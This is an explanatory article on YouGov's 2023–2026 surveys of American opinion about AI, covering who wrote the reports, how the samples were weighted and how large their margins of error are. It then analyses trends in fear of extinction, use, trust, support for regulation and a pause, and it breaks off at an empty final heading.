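# Jamie Ballard's YouGov reports on what Americans think about AI

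## Jamie Ballard and how YouGov makes its survey reports

Jamie Ballard is an American writer and data journalist who has reported on opinion surveys for YouGov, an international polling company. Starting in March 2024, YouGov published a series of reports on what Americans think about artificial intelligence (AI): whether they fear it could end humanity, how much they use and trust it, and whether they want more regulation of it. Writers on AI risk have cited the figures on fear of extinction, and others have criticised them. Each survey covers only about 1,100 people, all volunteers from YouGov's own pool, so how reliable the percentages are depends on how the company selects and counts its respondents.

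### Ballard's work

YouGov's website lists Ballard as a data journalist. She also writes about sexual health, skincare and mental health for Ro, an American telehealth company, and freelances for magazines including *Cosmopolitan*, *Good Housekeeping*, *Allure* and *Woman's Day*. Her Ro biography lists a bachelor's degree in journalism and media studies from San Diego State University and still includes YouGov among her regular outlets.

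Jamie Ballard's YouGov profile links to 36 articles, none of them about AI. They cover dating apps, burger toppings, household chores, body image, parental leave and the country's mood during the Covid-19 pandemic. Several have 2021 in the title, and none has a later year.

A 2019 article on loneliness is typical of YouGov's survey reports. YouGov surveyed 1,254 American adults online between 3 and 5 July 2019, and 30% of millennials said that they always or often felt lonely, compared with 20% of Generation X and 15% of baby boomers. The article leads with that contrast and adds further comparisons (22% of millennials reported having no friends). The writer acknowledges that YouGov did not ask why millennials were lonelier, and cites a University of Pennsylvania study linking social media to lower well-being. The opening line calls millennials "the social media generation", which suggests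 an explanation that the survey did not test. A note at the end gives the sample size and dates but no margin of error. The text names no author.

### Who wrote the AI reports

Four articles make up the core of the AI series.

| Survey dates | Adult citizens surveyed | Article |
|---|---|---|
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 | Americans' top feeling about AI: caution |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | Do Americans think AI will have a positive or negative impact on society? |
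| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | Americans are increasingly skeptical about AI's effects |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | Americans are increasingly likely to say AI will negatively affect society |

All four articles credit Carl Bialik and Taylor Orth with having "contributed to this article". News organisations normally use that wording for people who helped with a colleague's piece, which implies that someone else was the lead author. None of the four names a lead author in its text.

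Ballard is a plausible candidate, but her profile is inconclusive because its list of articles appears to stop more than two years before the first AI report came out. Bialik is YouGov's US politics editor and vice president of data science, and his list runs from autumn 2024 to November 2026. Three of the four AI reports came out in that period and none is on his list, which fits his credit as a contributor. The list for Orth, YouGov's director of survey data journalism, starts in August 2026, which is too late to help.

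The authorship of the related articles is also uncertain. The text of the April 2023 article on AI and human extinction has no author's name or contributor credit. YouGov's index of technology articles lists, without authors' names, 2024 pieces on AI and jobs, AI in careers and schools, consent for the use of personal data in training AI, and which technologies people expect to spread. Ballard is therefore confirmed as the author of the lifestyle articles on her profile but of none of the AI articles, which are safest to attribute to YouGov.

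### From question to article

At YouGov, the same person may write survey questions and report the results. Eli McKown-Dawson, now an elections analyst at the newsletter Silver Bulletin, wrote poll questions, designed questionnaires, and published articles on politics and culture when he worked at YouGov America. An advertisement for a YouGov data journalist, which the job site Jobijoba reposted, lists similar duties, including thinking up survey questions, drawing charts, and writing stories. Some of those stories would use YouGov's long-term data, which requires keeping a question's wording the same from one survey to the next, because people may answer a reworded question differently even if they haven't changed their minds.

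YouGov sometimes reworks its questions. After a very large poll on AI and extinction in April 2023 drew comments on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a second survey of 1,000 citizens within weeks. It dropped an earlier question about AI overtaking human intelligence, moved a question about pausing AI research after the extinction question so that it could not influence those answers, and placed AI in a list of nine possible causes of extinction. YouGov also wrote three versions of the pause question and randomly assigned one to each respondent. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so a large gap between their answers would have to come from the wording.

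Respondents come from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys and who earn points for taking part. YouGov says its panel has more than 29 million registered members in over 55 national markets. The surveys in these reports include only adult U.S. citizens, so the results do not represent the millions of adults who live in the United States without citizenship.

YouGov chose its respondents in March 2024 through a procedure called sample matching. It started with a random sample of people from the 2019 American Community Survey, a large government household survey, and balanced it by gender, age, race, education, region and voter registration. YouGov cannot contact these people, but it uses their traits to find similar members of its own panel. For a 45-year-old woman in the Midwest who has a college degree and is registered to vote, for example, it looks for the panel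 member who most resembles her. For the three later surveys, YouGov gives a shorter description, saying that it selected respondents from its panel and meant them to represent adult citizens.

The sample never matches the population perfectly, and some people answer more readily than others. YouGov corrects for this by weighting, or counting some respondents more than others. If college graduates make up 40% of a sample but 35% of the population, each graduate counts as 35/40, or 0.875 of a person, and everyone else as 65/60, or about 1.08. If 50% of graduates and 30% of the others then answer yes to a question, the raw result is 38% and the weighted result is 37%. YouGov weights by gender, age, race, education, voter registration, turnout and vote in the 2020 presidential election, and party identification, all at once. In the December 2024 survey, it added the 2024 presidential vote, with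 targets of 48% for Kamala Harris and 50% for Donald Trump.

For party identification, YouGov uses an answer each panel member gave earlier, which keeps short-term swings in party mood out of the weights. The targets changed from 33% Democratic and 31% Republican in March 2024 to 31% and 32% in the later surveys. This change is too small to disturb comparisons over time, since it would move the national figure by less than half a point even if Democrats and Republicans differed by 20 points on a question. The demographic targets did not change, and in June 2025 YouGov was still weighting to the 2019 population.

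YouGov then publishes two documents. One, the topline, gives the exact wording of each question and the percentage choosing each answer. The March 2024 topline, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), starts with the sample size, dates and margin of error. Its first question is which technology has most changed how people live (57% chose the internet and 27% the smartphone). YouGov reuses the title for later toplines, so readers have to tell them apart by date. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the topline for the March 2025 survey, and an August 2025 topline with the same title covers 1,122 citizens YouGov surveyed after the last of the four main reports.

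The article presents selected results from the topline, with comparisons by age, sex or use of AI and changes since earlier surveys. Figures can differ slightly between articles. In March 2025 YouGov reported that 42% of Americans did not trust AI to provide accurate information, but in June it gave the March figure as 43%. Rounding is the most likely cause, because the sum of two rounded percentages can differ by a point from the rounded total. A one-point change between articles may therefore not reflect a change in opinion.

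### What the margin of error covers

For each of the four main reports YouGov states a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The figure describes the luck of the draw. A different 1,100 people, chosen in the same way, would have given somewhat different answers, and at the customary 95% level of confidence about 95 in every 100 such samples would land within the margin of the true figure. For a simple random sample the formula is

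margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where *n* is the number of respondents and *p* the share giving a certain answer. The margin is widest when *p* is one half. With the 1,073 respondents of March 2024 the formula yields 3.0 points, yet the topline states 3.9. Weighting probably explains the gap: when some people count for more than others, the result leans on fewer of them. A margin of 3.9 points is what a simple random sample of about 630 people would have. The April 2023 extinction survey had fewer respondents than any of the four, 1,000, and a *smaller* stated margin of about 3 points. That is the figure the plain formula gives, so YouGov had apparently left the effect of weighting out.

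Larger samples reduce the margin of error, but halving it takes four times as many people. Pew Research Center (2025), a nonpartisan American research organisation, surveyed 5,023 adults about AI in June 2025 and reported a margin of 1.6 percentage points.

The 4-point margin of error applies to one percentage from one whole sample. A change between two surveys is subject to sampling error in both, so its margin is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. The share of Americans who felt sceptical about AI rose by more than that, from 36% in December 2024 to 44% in March 2025. Some other changes were smaller than the margin. Between March and June 2025, the share who were very concerned rose by five points on each of four possible effects of AI: dependency on technology, loss of creativity and drive, deepfakes, and less face-to-face contact. These rises don't count as four separate pieces of evidence,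 because the same 1,112 people gave all four June answers, and a sample that happened to include a few more worried people would have raised all four figures.

Smaller groups have wider margins of error. People who used AI tools at least weekly made up 32% of Americans in the June 2025 survey, or roughly 360 respondents, so their margin is about 7 points. Most differences YouGov reports between weekly users and everyone else are far larger than that.

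The margin of error doesn't include errors that would remain even if YouGov surveyed a million people, such as those caused by question wording. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys on AI for the publication Our World in Data and found that many people take a middle answer when they can. In a recent Pew survey, 37% chose the middle answer, 52% were more concerned than excited, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. Without the middle option, many of that 37% would have had to pick a side. But all five surveys found more negative than positive views, so on this subject wording seems to change the size of the gap but not its direction. The margin also excludes any question-order effect, a change in answers caused by what respondents were asked or told earlier in the survey, which became a point of dispute over the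 extinction figures.

People who sign up to answer YouGov's surveys for points may differ from people who never would. Weighting corrects only for differences tied to the traits it uses. YouGov's published lists of those traits include age, education and past vote, but not time spent online or use of AI. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) instead used a panel that Pew built by drawing home addresses at random across the country, which gives nearly every adult some chance of selection. Pew has also supplied tablets and data plans to members without internet at home. People can turn down Pew's invitation, but they cannot join without one.

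How much this matters depends on the subject. A commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, points to a British case from Sturgis and Kuha (2022), in which YouGov's estimate of problem gambling was far higher than those of firms that sampled at random and could reach people who do not use the internet. This is presumably because people at high risk prefer to gamble online, where YouGov also finds its respondents. Surveys about AI could plausibly be distorted in a similar way, since an online survey will miss most people who avoid screens. The direction of the distortion is harder to guess. YouGov's figures may understate fear of AI if the missing people are those most afraid of computers, or overstate it if they are people who seldom think about AI and would have told an interviewer that it does not worry them.

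## Do Americans fear that AI will end humanity?

Between April 2023 and April 2026, YouGov asked Americans at least eight times whether they were concerned that AI would end humanity. The share who were concerned never reached half. It started at 46%, fell to 36% by December 2024 and rose to 45% by spring 2026.

YouGov asks, "How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI will cause ..." Surveys since March 2024 spell out "artificial intelligence (AI)". People can answer very, somewhat, not very or not at all concerned, or not sure. The question measures worry rather than likelihood, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred and someone who thinks it nearly certain could both reasonably answer "very concerned".

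### The results since 2023

| Survey dates | Respondents | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 (large poll) | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 citizens | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 citizens | 15% | 24% | 39% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 citizens | – | – | 36% |
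| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 citizens | 14% | 23% | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 citizens | 18% | 27% | 45% |

The November 2023 row comes from a one-day poll by YouGov (2023), and its split is correct only if the published percentages run in the usual order, from "very concerned" to "not sure". YouGov reported only the total for December 2024. The newest row comes from YouGov's topline *AI* (2026).

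Three of YouGov's articles each compared their result with only one earlier survey. In December 2024, YouGov noted that fewer people were concerned than in April 2023. In March 2025, it described concern as little changed since December. The article on the June 2025 survey (YouGov, 2025) reported a rise from 37% to 43% since March and did not mention the earlier fall. All three comparisons are correct, but someone who read only the June article could easily conclude that fear of extinction had reached a new high. It was three points lower than in April 2023, a difference small enough to be sampling error.

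Most of the June rise was in the share of Americans who are "somewhat concerned," which went up four points. The share who are "very concerned" rose two points, from 14% to 16%, and has stayed between 14% and 19% throughout the series.

The share of Americans who are unconcerned has changed more than the share who are concerned. In March 2025, 49% were not very or not at all concerned, compared with 37% who were concerned. By April 2026, the unconcerned share had fallen to 38%, and more people were concerned than unconcerned. The remaining 18% were not sure.

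Two other surveys don't belong in the table because they asked different questions. In August 2025, YouGov had people pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 16% included robots or AI. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), the topline for a survey of 2,177 citizens in February and March 2026, has a question worded almost identically to the one about AI, but it asks whether "a technology" will end the human race. YouGov reported that 41% were concerned.

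The 41% is four points lower than the figure for AI a month later, although anyone worried about AI should also be worried about "a technology." The gap is within the combined margin of error of about 4.7 points, but it could also be real, because a named threat is easier to picture than an unnamed one. Either way, the 41% doesn't show a dip in concern about AI.

### Was the rise in 2025 real?

YouGov put the change from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June near the top of an article. Comparing this six-point change with its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance in who was sampled, helps show whether chance could easily explain it. Chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about two standard errors (1.96, to be exact).

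Suppose that both surveys were simple random samples, in which every respondent counts equally. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.37 × 0.63 / 1,132 + 0.43 × 0.57 / 1,112) = 0.0206

or about 2.1 percentage points. Six points is 2.9 times that. If opinion had not changed at all, luck would produce a gap this large only about four times in a thousand.

But respondents did not count equally. In the March 2025 survey, YouGov's weights ran from 0.052 to 6.062, so the person who counted most had more than 100 times the influence of the person who counted least. The weights had a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 0.921. A common approximation turns that into an effective sample size, meaning the number of equally counted people who would give an equally precise result:

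1,132 / (1 + 0.921²) ≈ 612

YouGov states a margin of error of 4.0 points, which is the margin for a simple random sample of 612 people. YouGov gives about the same margin for June.

The 4-point margin of error applies to a share of 50%. It is 3.86 points at 37% and 3.96 at 43%, so the margin for the difference is √(3.86² + 3.96²), or about 5.5 points. The data are therefore consistent with a rise of anywhere from half a point to more than 11 points. The measured rise of 6 points is only 2.1 standard errors, and if opinion hadn't changed, sampling error would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time.

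This second calculation is fairer because 37% and 43% are weighted figures. The simple version treats the March survey as if it held 1,132 people's worth of information, when it held little more than half that. The second version could overstate the error, since weighting can also reduce error when people's answers depend heavily on the traits used for weighting. But weighting on gender and party can't have helped much in March 2025, when men and women differed by only one point on this question and Democrats and Republicans by three.

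Even 2.1 standard errors may overstate the strength of the result. Because YouGov rounds to whole numbers, the gap between the two survey results before rounding could be from five to seven points, and a five-point gap would fall short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. YouGov also asked many other questions in both surveys and naturally wrote about those whose answers had changed, and with enough questions, a few changes will cross the threshold by chance.

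The April 2026 survey is better evidence than further work on the June figures because it used a new sample. Concern was 45%, eight points higher than in March 2025, and that difference is 2.9 standard errors even after adjusting for weighting. The low March 2025 figure is also unlikely to be a fluke, since it was within a point of the December 2024 figure.

Concern had earlier fallen by more than it rose, dropping ten points between the April 2023 poll, which had a smaller sample, and December 2024. That is about 3.5 standard errors if the 2023 poll had a weighted margin of error of 4 points. No drop between consecutive polls was large enough to be convincing by itself.

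### Who is more concerned

The largest changes appear when the results are broken down by age. The figures below add the percentages of people who were "very" and "somewhat" concerned in YouGov's toplines. The April 2023 figures instead come from YouGov's article, which gave results only for the youngest and oldest adults.

| Age | April 2023 | March 2024 | March 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
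| 18–29 | 60% | 38% | 27% | 43% |
| 30–44 | – | 35% | 42% | 43% |
| 45–64 | – | 48% | 41% | 48% |
| 65 and over | 30% | 33% | 35% | 44% |

In April 2023, adults under 30 were twice as likely as those 65 and over to be concerned about AI ending humanity. The large poll that month also found less concern among older people, so the pattern did not depend on one small sample. By March 2025 the youngest adults were the least concerned group, and a year later the age groups were about equally concerned.

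The figures for people under 30 are rough because the samples were small. The March 2024 survey had 155 respondents in that group, for a margin of error of about 10 points, and the two later surveys had about 280 each, for a margin of about 8. But the fall from 60% to 27% is far too large for sampling error to explain, and the later rise of 16 points also exceeds the margin of about 10 points for that change. People under 30 are roughly a fifth of American adults, so a 33-point fall among them would account for six or seven of the nine points by which the national figure fell over that period. Among people 65 and over, concern rose gradually throughout.

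In December 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it could end humanity, compared with 36% of all Americans, which implies about 34% among everyone else. Only 12% of respondents, or roughly 130 people, claimed that much knowledge, so the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. YouGov did not test what people knew, and some who claimed to know a great deal may simply follow AI news closely.

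In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. YouGov's later toplines do not break this question down by AI use, so it is unclear whether the gap lasted. One reason to doubt it is that adults under 30 were the least concerned age group in March 2025, even though half of them used AI at least weekly, a larger share than in any older group.

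People who have ever worked in the technology industry seem about as concerned as Americans overall. On the 2026 question about "a technology", 43% of them were concerned, compared with 41% of all respondents.

Men and women have given nearly the same answers each time, although women are more likely to say they feel concerned about advances in AI generally (52% to 41% in March 2025). Racial and income groups differ more in how concerned they are than in whether they are concerned at all. In the three surveys with full toplines, 22% to 25% of Black Americans were very concerned, compared with 12% to 15% of White Americans. When the somewhat concerned are included, the two groups were never more than about seven points apart. People with family incomes under $50,000 were also more likely to be very concerned than those with $100,000 or more, by seven or eight points each time.

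Party differences were small until recently. In March 2024, Republicans were slightly more concerned than Democrats (43% to 40%). In April 2026, Democrats were slightly more concerned (52% to 48%), and independents were at 38%. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published later in 2026, shows a wider gap by ideology. From 2023 to 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%). A differently worded question from September 2026 also showed a gap, with 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

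### Why concern fell and then recovered

YouGov's articles barely explain these changes, and none of the obvious explanations has good support. The June 2025 article comes closest, with an opening that links people's changing feelings to the rapid development of AI tools. But the tools were also improving quickly in 2023 and 2024, when concern was falling.

The share of Americans who thought AI was already more intelligent than people, or likely to become so, was 58% in March 2024, 60% in March 2025 and 54% in April 2026, when concern about extinction was highest. This suggests that better AI tools did not cause the concern, because people frightened by them should also have become more likely to expect AI to outdo humans.

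Growing familiarity with AI also can't by itself explain why concern fell and then rose again. Weekly use rose from 22% of Americans in March 2024 to 28% a year later, which fits the fall in concern. But it kept rising, to 32% in June 2025 and 37% in April 2026, while concern went back up.

News coverage is a more plausible cause of the fall. The April 2023 polls followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders asked for a pause in some AI development, and worry may have faded with the publicity. If so, general unease about AI should have faded too, but there is little sign that it did. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2023, and 51%, 50% and 52% in the next three years. Among adults under 30, this concern kept rising, even though their fear of extinction fell by more than half between April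 2023 and March 2025. Pew's yearly question could have missed a short dip, but young people do not seem to have simply relaxed about AI.

Concern about extinction moved roughly in line with expectations about AI's effect on society, which were least negative in December 2024 and most negative in June 2025. This suggests a broader change in mood but doesn't explain what caused it.

Changes in the surveys might also have affected the results. In April 2026 the extinction question came last, after questions about AI's possible harms, conscious machines and the military use of deadly force, which could have made respondents more pessimistic. But in March 2025 it also came last, after a list of 15 possible harms, and only 37% were concerned, compared with 39% in March 2024, when the published questions included no such list. If asking about harms first simply raised concern, the March 2025 figure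 would be expected to be the higher of the two. Questions missing from the published toplines could still have had an effect. The toplines leave out 62 questions from March 2024, 103 from March 2025 and 55 from April 2026.

Politics may explain what happened later in 2026, but it doesn't explain the earlier recovery well. Between March 2025 and April 2026, concern rose by 14 points among Democrats and 13 among Republicans, and did not change among independents. Concern among conservatives appears flat, at 45% in 2023 and 44% in 2026, but with only two data points, it could have had a similar fall and recovery in between.

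## Use, trust, regulation and a pause

Americans use AI more often than they did in 2024, but they don't trust it much more. A growing majority wants more regulation. The share who expect AI to harm society fell, rose and then levelled off.

The table shows responses to the questions YouGov repeated in the four main reports and in its April 2026 topline. "Distrust" means trusting AI "not much" or "not at all" with a task, and a dash means YouGov did not publish the figure.

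| | March 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | June 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools at least weekly | 22% | – | 28% | 32% | 37% |
| Ever use AI tools | 44% | 59% | 56% | – | 65% |
| Distrust AI's accuracy | 45% | 40% | 42% | 50% | 45% |
| Distrust AI to make unbiased decisions | 55% | 52% | 54% | 57% | 56% |
| Distrust AI to make ethical decisions | 62% | 58% | 65% | 67% | 64% |
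| Expect a negative effect on society | 42% | 34% | 40% | 47% | 46% |
| Expect a positive effect on society | 27% | 35% | 30% | 26% | 31% |
| Want more regulation | 67% | 68% | 71% | – | 75% |

Sampling error alone could explain most changes of less than five or six points between two columns.

### How people use AI

Weekly use rose by 15 points in two years, far more than sampling error could explain. Lately, people have been using AI more often, but the share who use it at all has barely changed. In April 2025, 63% of Americans used AI tools at least occasionally, according to YouGov's topline *AI Uses* (2025), and a year later 65% did. Over the same year, daily use rose from 13% to 18%, and the share of workers using AI on the job at least once a day rose from 9% to 16%.

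YouGov reported in its article on its March 2024 survey that 44% of Americans used AI, but in December it gave the March figure as 51%. Both figures are probably correct, because YouGov ran more than one AI survey that month. The 44% comes from a survey on 14–18 March. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a survey of 1,145 citizens on 18–21 March, the answers from "multiple times per day" to "less frequently than monthly" add up to 52%, which fits the 51% allowing for rounding.

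Almost the same share of people in the two surveys said they never used AI (37% and 36%). The surveys differed mainly in the share who were not sure, which was 20% in the first and 14% in the second. Some people evidently could not tell whether what they used counted as an AI tool. Overall use grew by 15 points between March and December 2024 when measured from the first survey, but by only eight when measured from the second. Weekly use was 22% in one survey and 23% in the other, so it is a safer measure of change.

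In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), from early April, 60% of people who use AI had used it to look up an answer, 40% to get clarification on a complex topic and 35% to amuse themselves. Fewer had talked to it for companionship (14%) or used it for coding (11%) or therapy (6%). Most Americans (54%) never use AI to help them write. Among those who do, 14% have had it write whole documents or messages that they sent without editing.

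Use of AI to look up answers had risen by nine points since April 2025, and use of it to get clarification had risen by seven. Most other changes were within sampling error. The share who had ever used AI to translate text fell from 31% to 26%. Nobody can undo having used it, so small changes in these lists may not reflect real changes in use.

YouGov did not name ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in any of these questions. The closest figures are in the March 2024 topline, which found that 22% of Americans had used chatbots in the past month and 23% had used text generation. A ChatGPT user could reasonably have ticked either or both.

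Few people seem to depend on AI. When YouGov asked in August 2025 how losing it would affect daily activities outside work, 51% expected no difference, 18% thought those activities would be easier and 13% thought they would be harder.

### Trust

People distrust AI most when a task calls for moral judgement. In April 2026, 64% distrusted it to make ethical decisions, while 45% distrusted it to provide accurate information. When YouGov asked whom people trusted more with decisions about deadly force, 53% chose U.S. military leaders, 3% chose the military's AI systems, and 16% trusted both equally.

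In June 2025, YouGov wrote that distrust of AI's accuracy was growing, having risen seven points since March. By April 2026 it had fallen back to 45%, the same as in March 2024. Although AI tools improved a great deal over those two years, the share of Americans who trusted their accuracy rose only from 43% to 47%, while the share who were unsure fell from 13% to 8%.

### Did pessimism grow steadily?

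In the June 2025 article, YouGov also made its strongest claim about a trend, that the share of Americans expecting AI to have a negative effect on society had "steadily increased", from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March, 41% in April and 47% in June. The figures are right, and a 13-point rise is too large to be sampling error. But the series starts at the lowest point on record. The share was already 42% and 44% in the two March 2024 surveys, so it had risen only three to five points between then and June 2025.

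Respondents to the December 2024 survey were unusually positive on other questions too. Distrust was lower than in any other column of the table, and only 28% of workers were concerned about losing their job or hours to AI. In June 2025 YouGov described that worry as steady at 34% or 35% since 2023, without mentioning the 28%. These lows all come from one sample, which may have included too many optimists. The survey also ran over the Thanksgiving weekend, which may have affected who responded.

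Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop from 42% to 34%. The drop is about 2.9 standard errors, and fear of extinction remained low in a new sample in March 2025. There was probably a real dip in late 2024, though the survey may have exaggerated it.

Pessimism did not keep climbing after June 2025. The negative share was 45% in August, 49% in January in YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), and 46% in April. The four surveys since June 2025 average about 47%, compared with 43% for the two from March 2024. Pooling them reduces the margin of error for the difference to about 3.3 points, so there has probably been a small rise over two years.

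Negative opinions of AI have intensified more than they have spread. In the March 2024 surveys, 18% and 19% of Americans expected AI to have a "very negative" effect, and in April 2026, 24% did.

The modest national change also hides large shifts that partly cancel out. Between the second March 2024 survey and April 2026, the share expecting a negative effect rose from 29% to 44% among adults under 30 and fell from 56% to 44% among those 65 and over. Republicans were more pessimistic than Democrats in March 2024 (53% to 35%), but Democrats were more pessimistic two years later (51% to 41%). Each of these shifts is larger than its margin of error, though only just for the oldest group. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, and people may be more optimistic about a new technology when their own party is in power, but YouGov's questions do not test that.

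Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In April 2025, 53% thought AI would reduce the total number of jobs in the country, and a year later 64% did. Workers' expectations for their own industries have been less consistent. In June 2025, YouGov reported that 31% of workers expected AI to reduce jobs in their industry, down from 48% in August 2024, but by April 2026 the figure had risen to 41%.

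In April 2026, 28% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on their own life, compared with 46% for society. YouGov has also found on many other topics that Americans are more positive about their own lives than about other people's.

### Why users trust AI more

Weekly users of AI trust it more than other Americans do and are more optimistic about its effects. In March 2025, YouGov found that 82% of weekly users trusted AI to provide accurate information, compared with 35% of other Americans, and 55% trusted it to make ethical decisions, compared with 11%. Weekly users were also more likely to expect AI to have a positive effect on society (56% to 19%).

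The surveys can't show that using AI makes people trust it, because they measured use and trust at the same time. People who already trust AI have more reason to use it every week. And people who gave up on AI after getting wrong answers no longer count as weekly users, so those who remain are a more satisfied group.

A third possibility is that some other factor, most obviously age, makes people both use AI and trust it. Among adults under 30 in March 2025, half used AI weekly and 64% trusted its accuracy, compared with 9% and 37% of those 65 and over.

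But age explains only a small part of the gap. If trust depended on age alone, weekly users would trust AI as much as other people their age. About 53% of weekly users and 46% of everyone else would then trust AI's accuracy, a gap of about seven points, compared with the actual gap of 47 points. This estimate uses the rates for all four age groups in the YouGov topline and approximate population shares of 20%, 25%, 33% and 22% from youngest to oldest.

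Changes over time offer a weak test of whether use builds trust. Weekly use grew from 28% to 37%. If taking up AI raised a person's chance of trusting its accuracy by the full 47 points, that growth should have added about four points to trust nationally (0.09 × 47 = 4.2). Instead, trust went from 48% to 47%. This gives some reason to doubt that use explains the whole 47-point gap, but it does not rule out a real effect, because sampling error could hide a four-point rise and bad publicity could have cancelled it out.

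The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society also rose among weekly users, from 17% in March 2025 to 27% in June. The national figures imply a rise from 50% to about 56% among everyone else.

To find out whether use builds trust, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after they started using AI, or randomly assign some people to start using it.

### What kind of regulation people want

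The share of Americans who want AI to be more regulated rose from 67% in March 2024 to 75% in April 2026. The share who want it "much more" regulated fell from 41% to 34% by December 2024, then rose to 48%. Only 5% wanted less regulation at the start and 4% at the end.

Most of this rise seems to come from unsure people making up their minds rather than from people who had been content with the existing rules changing their view. The share who were not sure fell from 19% in March 2024 to 11% in April 2026. Among people who gave an opinion, the share who wanted more regulation barely changed, from 83% (67 out of 81) to 84% (75 out of 89).

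In April 2025, majorities of Democrats (79%), Republicans (71%) and independents (68%) wanted more regulation of AI. Support was higher among adults 65 and over (84%) than among those under 30 (65%).

Other questions give some idea of what people mean by "more regulated". In January 2026, YouGov asked whether publicly available AI tools should be allowed to do 15 different things. Large majorities would not allow instructions for making illegal drugs (87%) or weapons (81%). People were more divided about investment and financial advice, which 40% would allow and 35% would not. On health, 54% would not let AI provide medical information, even if it stopped short of a definitive diagnosis or treatment plan. Yet in April, 30% of Americans had used AI to get health advice.

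Many people would also hold AI companies legally responsible for harm. If someone uses AI to create content that encourages self-harm, 51% think both the company and the user should be responsible, 23% only the company and 19% only the user, according to YouGov in April 2026.

Americans agree less on which level of government should make the rules. In the same survey, 40% opposed the federal government blocking states from passing their own AI laws, 31% supported it, and 30% were not sure, nearly three times the share who were unsure about regulation in general.

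### The six-month pause

In April 2023, days after an open letter called for a pause on some AI development, YouGov asked 20,810 adults about this much stronger measure. The question first described the letter's call for researchers worldwide to stop developing certain large AI systems for at least six months, and the signatories' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether people would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". 69% supported a pause and 13% opposed it.

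The wording gave only one side of the argument, which could have inflated support. In its follow-up poll of 1,000 citizens that month, YouGov therefore assigned each respondent at random to one of three versions:

| Version | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the letter or any arguments | 57% | 22% |
| The original wording | 61% | 19% |
| The original wording plus critics' objections | 60% | 20% |

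The critics objected that the letter overstated the risks and that a pause threatened research with large social and economic benefits. Adding these objections to the question made almost no difference to the responses. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least for the versions tested.

The test was too small to support much more than that. About 333 people answered each version, so the margin of error for the difference between two versions is at least 7.6 points, and nearer 10 after allowing for weighting. The test could easily have missed a five-point effect. But it does show that support did not depend on the one-sided description, since 57% of those who were not told about the letter still backed a pause.

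The larger difference is between the two polls. The same wording got 69% support in the first and 61% in the second. YouGov pointed out that the first poll came shortly after the letter's release, when publicity may have raised support. The second poll also covered only citizens, and its question about the pause followed a series of questions on human extinction, though those would more likely have raised support than lowered it. Only a third of the second sample answered this wording, so some of the eight-point gap could be due to chance.

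People who used AI somewhat or very often were at least as likely as Americans overall to support a pause. They were also more likely to oppose one, because far fewer of them were unsure.

None of the four main reports returned to the idea of a pause, but YouGov has since asked about the speed of AI development. In its poll for *The Economist* from 29 May to 1 June 2026, 65% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, 22% said the pace was about right and 1% said it was too slow. Majorities of Democrats (71%), Republicans (66%) and independents (59%) said "too quickly". In response to a similar question earlier in May, 71% of Americans had said "too fast".

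Someone who finds the pace too fast might want stricter rules or slower adoption at work and in schools rather than a pause. Concern about the pace doesn't seem to come mainly from fear of extinction. In the same poll, only 22% agreed with a statement adapted from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, while half disagreed.

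## How the extinction figures were cited and criticised

Most people who cited or criticised YouGov's figures on AI and extinction were discussing its two polls of April 2023. The four main reports attracted far less attention. Writers generally copied the percentages correctly, and the disputes are mainly about what respondents mean by "concerned".

### Citations of the 2023 polls

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people interested in AI risk write, accurately reported the results of the first poll, YouGov (2023). Its author acknowledged judging differences between groups by eye, without statistical tests. The politics podcast of FiveThirtyEight, an American site known for analysing polls, also discussed the results.

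*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, a 2024 academic paper, describes a 2023 survey that used YouGov's wording and found 51.5% concerned, compared with YouGov's 46%. The paper does not test whether the difference was significant, because the researchers lacked detailed information about the YouGov results. YouGov's first poll was so large that its own sampling error was only about one point. By a rough estimate, a gap of 5.5 points would therefore be significant if the second survey's effective sample size, after weighting, was more than about 330, which most national surveys exceed. The difference is probably real, and one possible cause is that a survey largely about sentient AI made people more anxious.

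### Citations of the later reports

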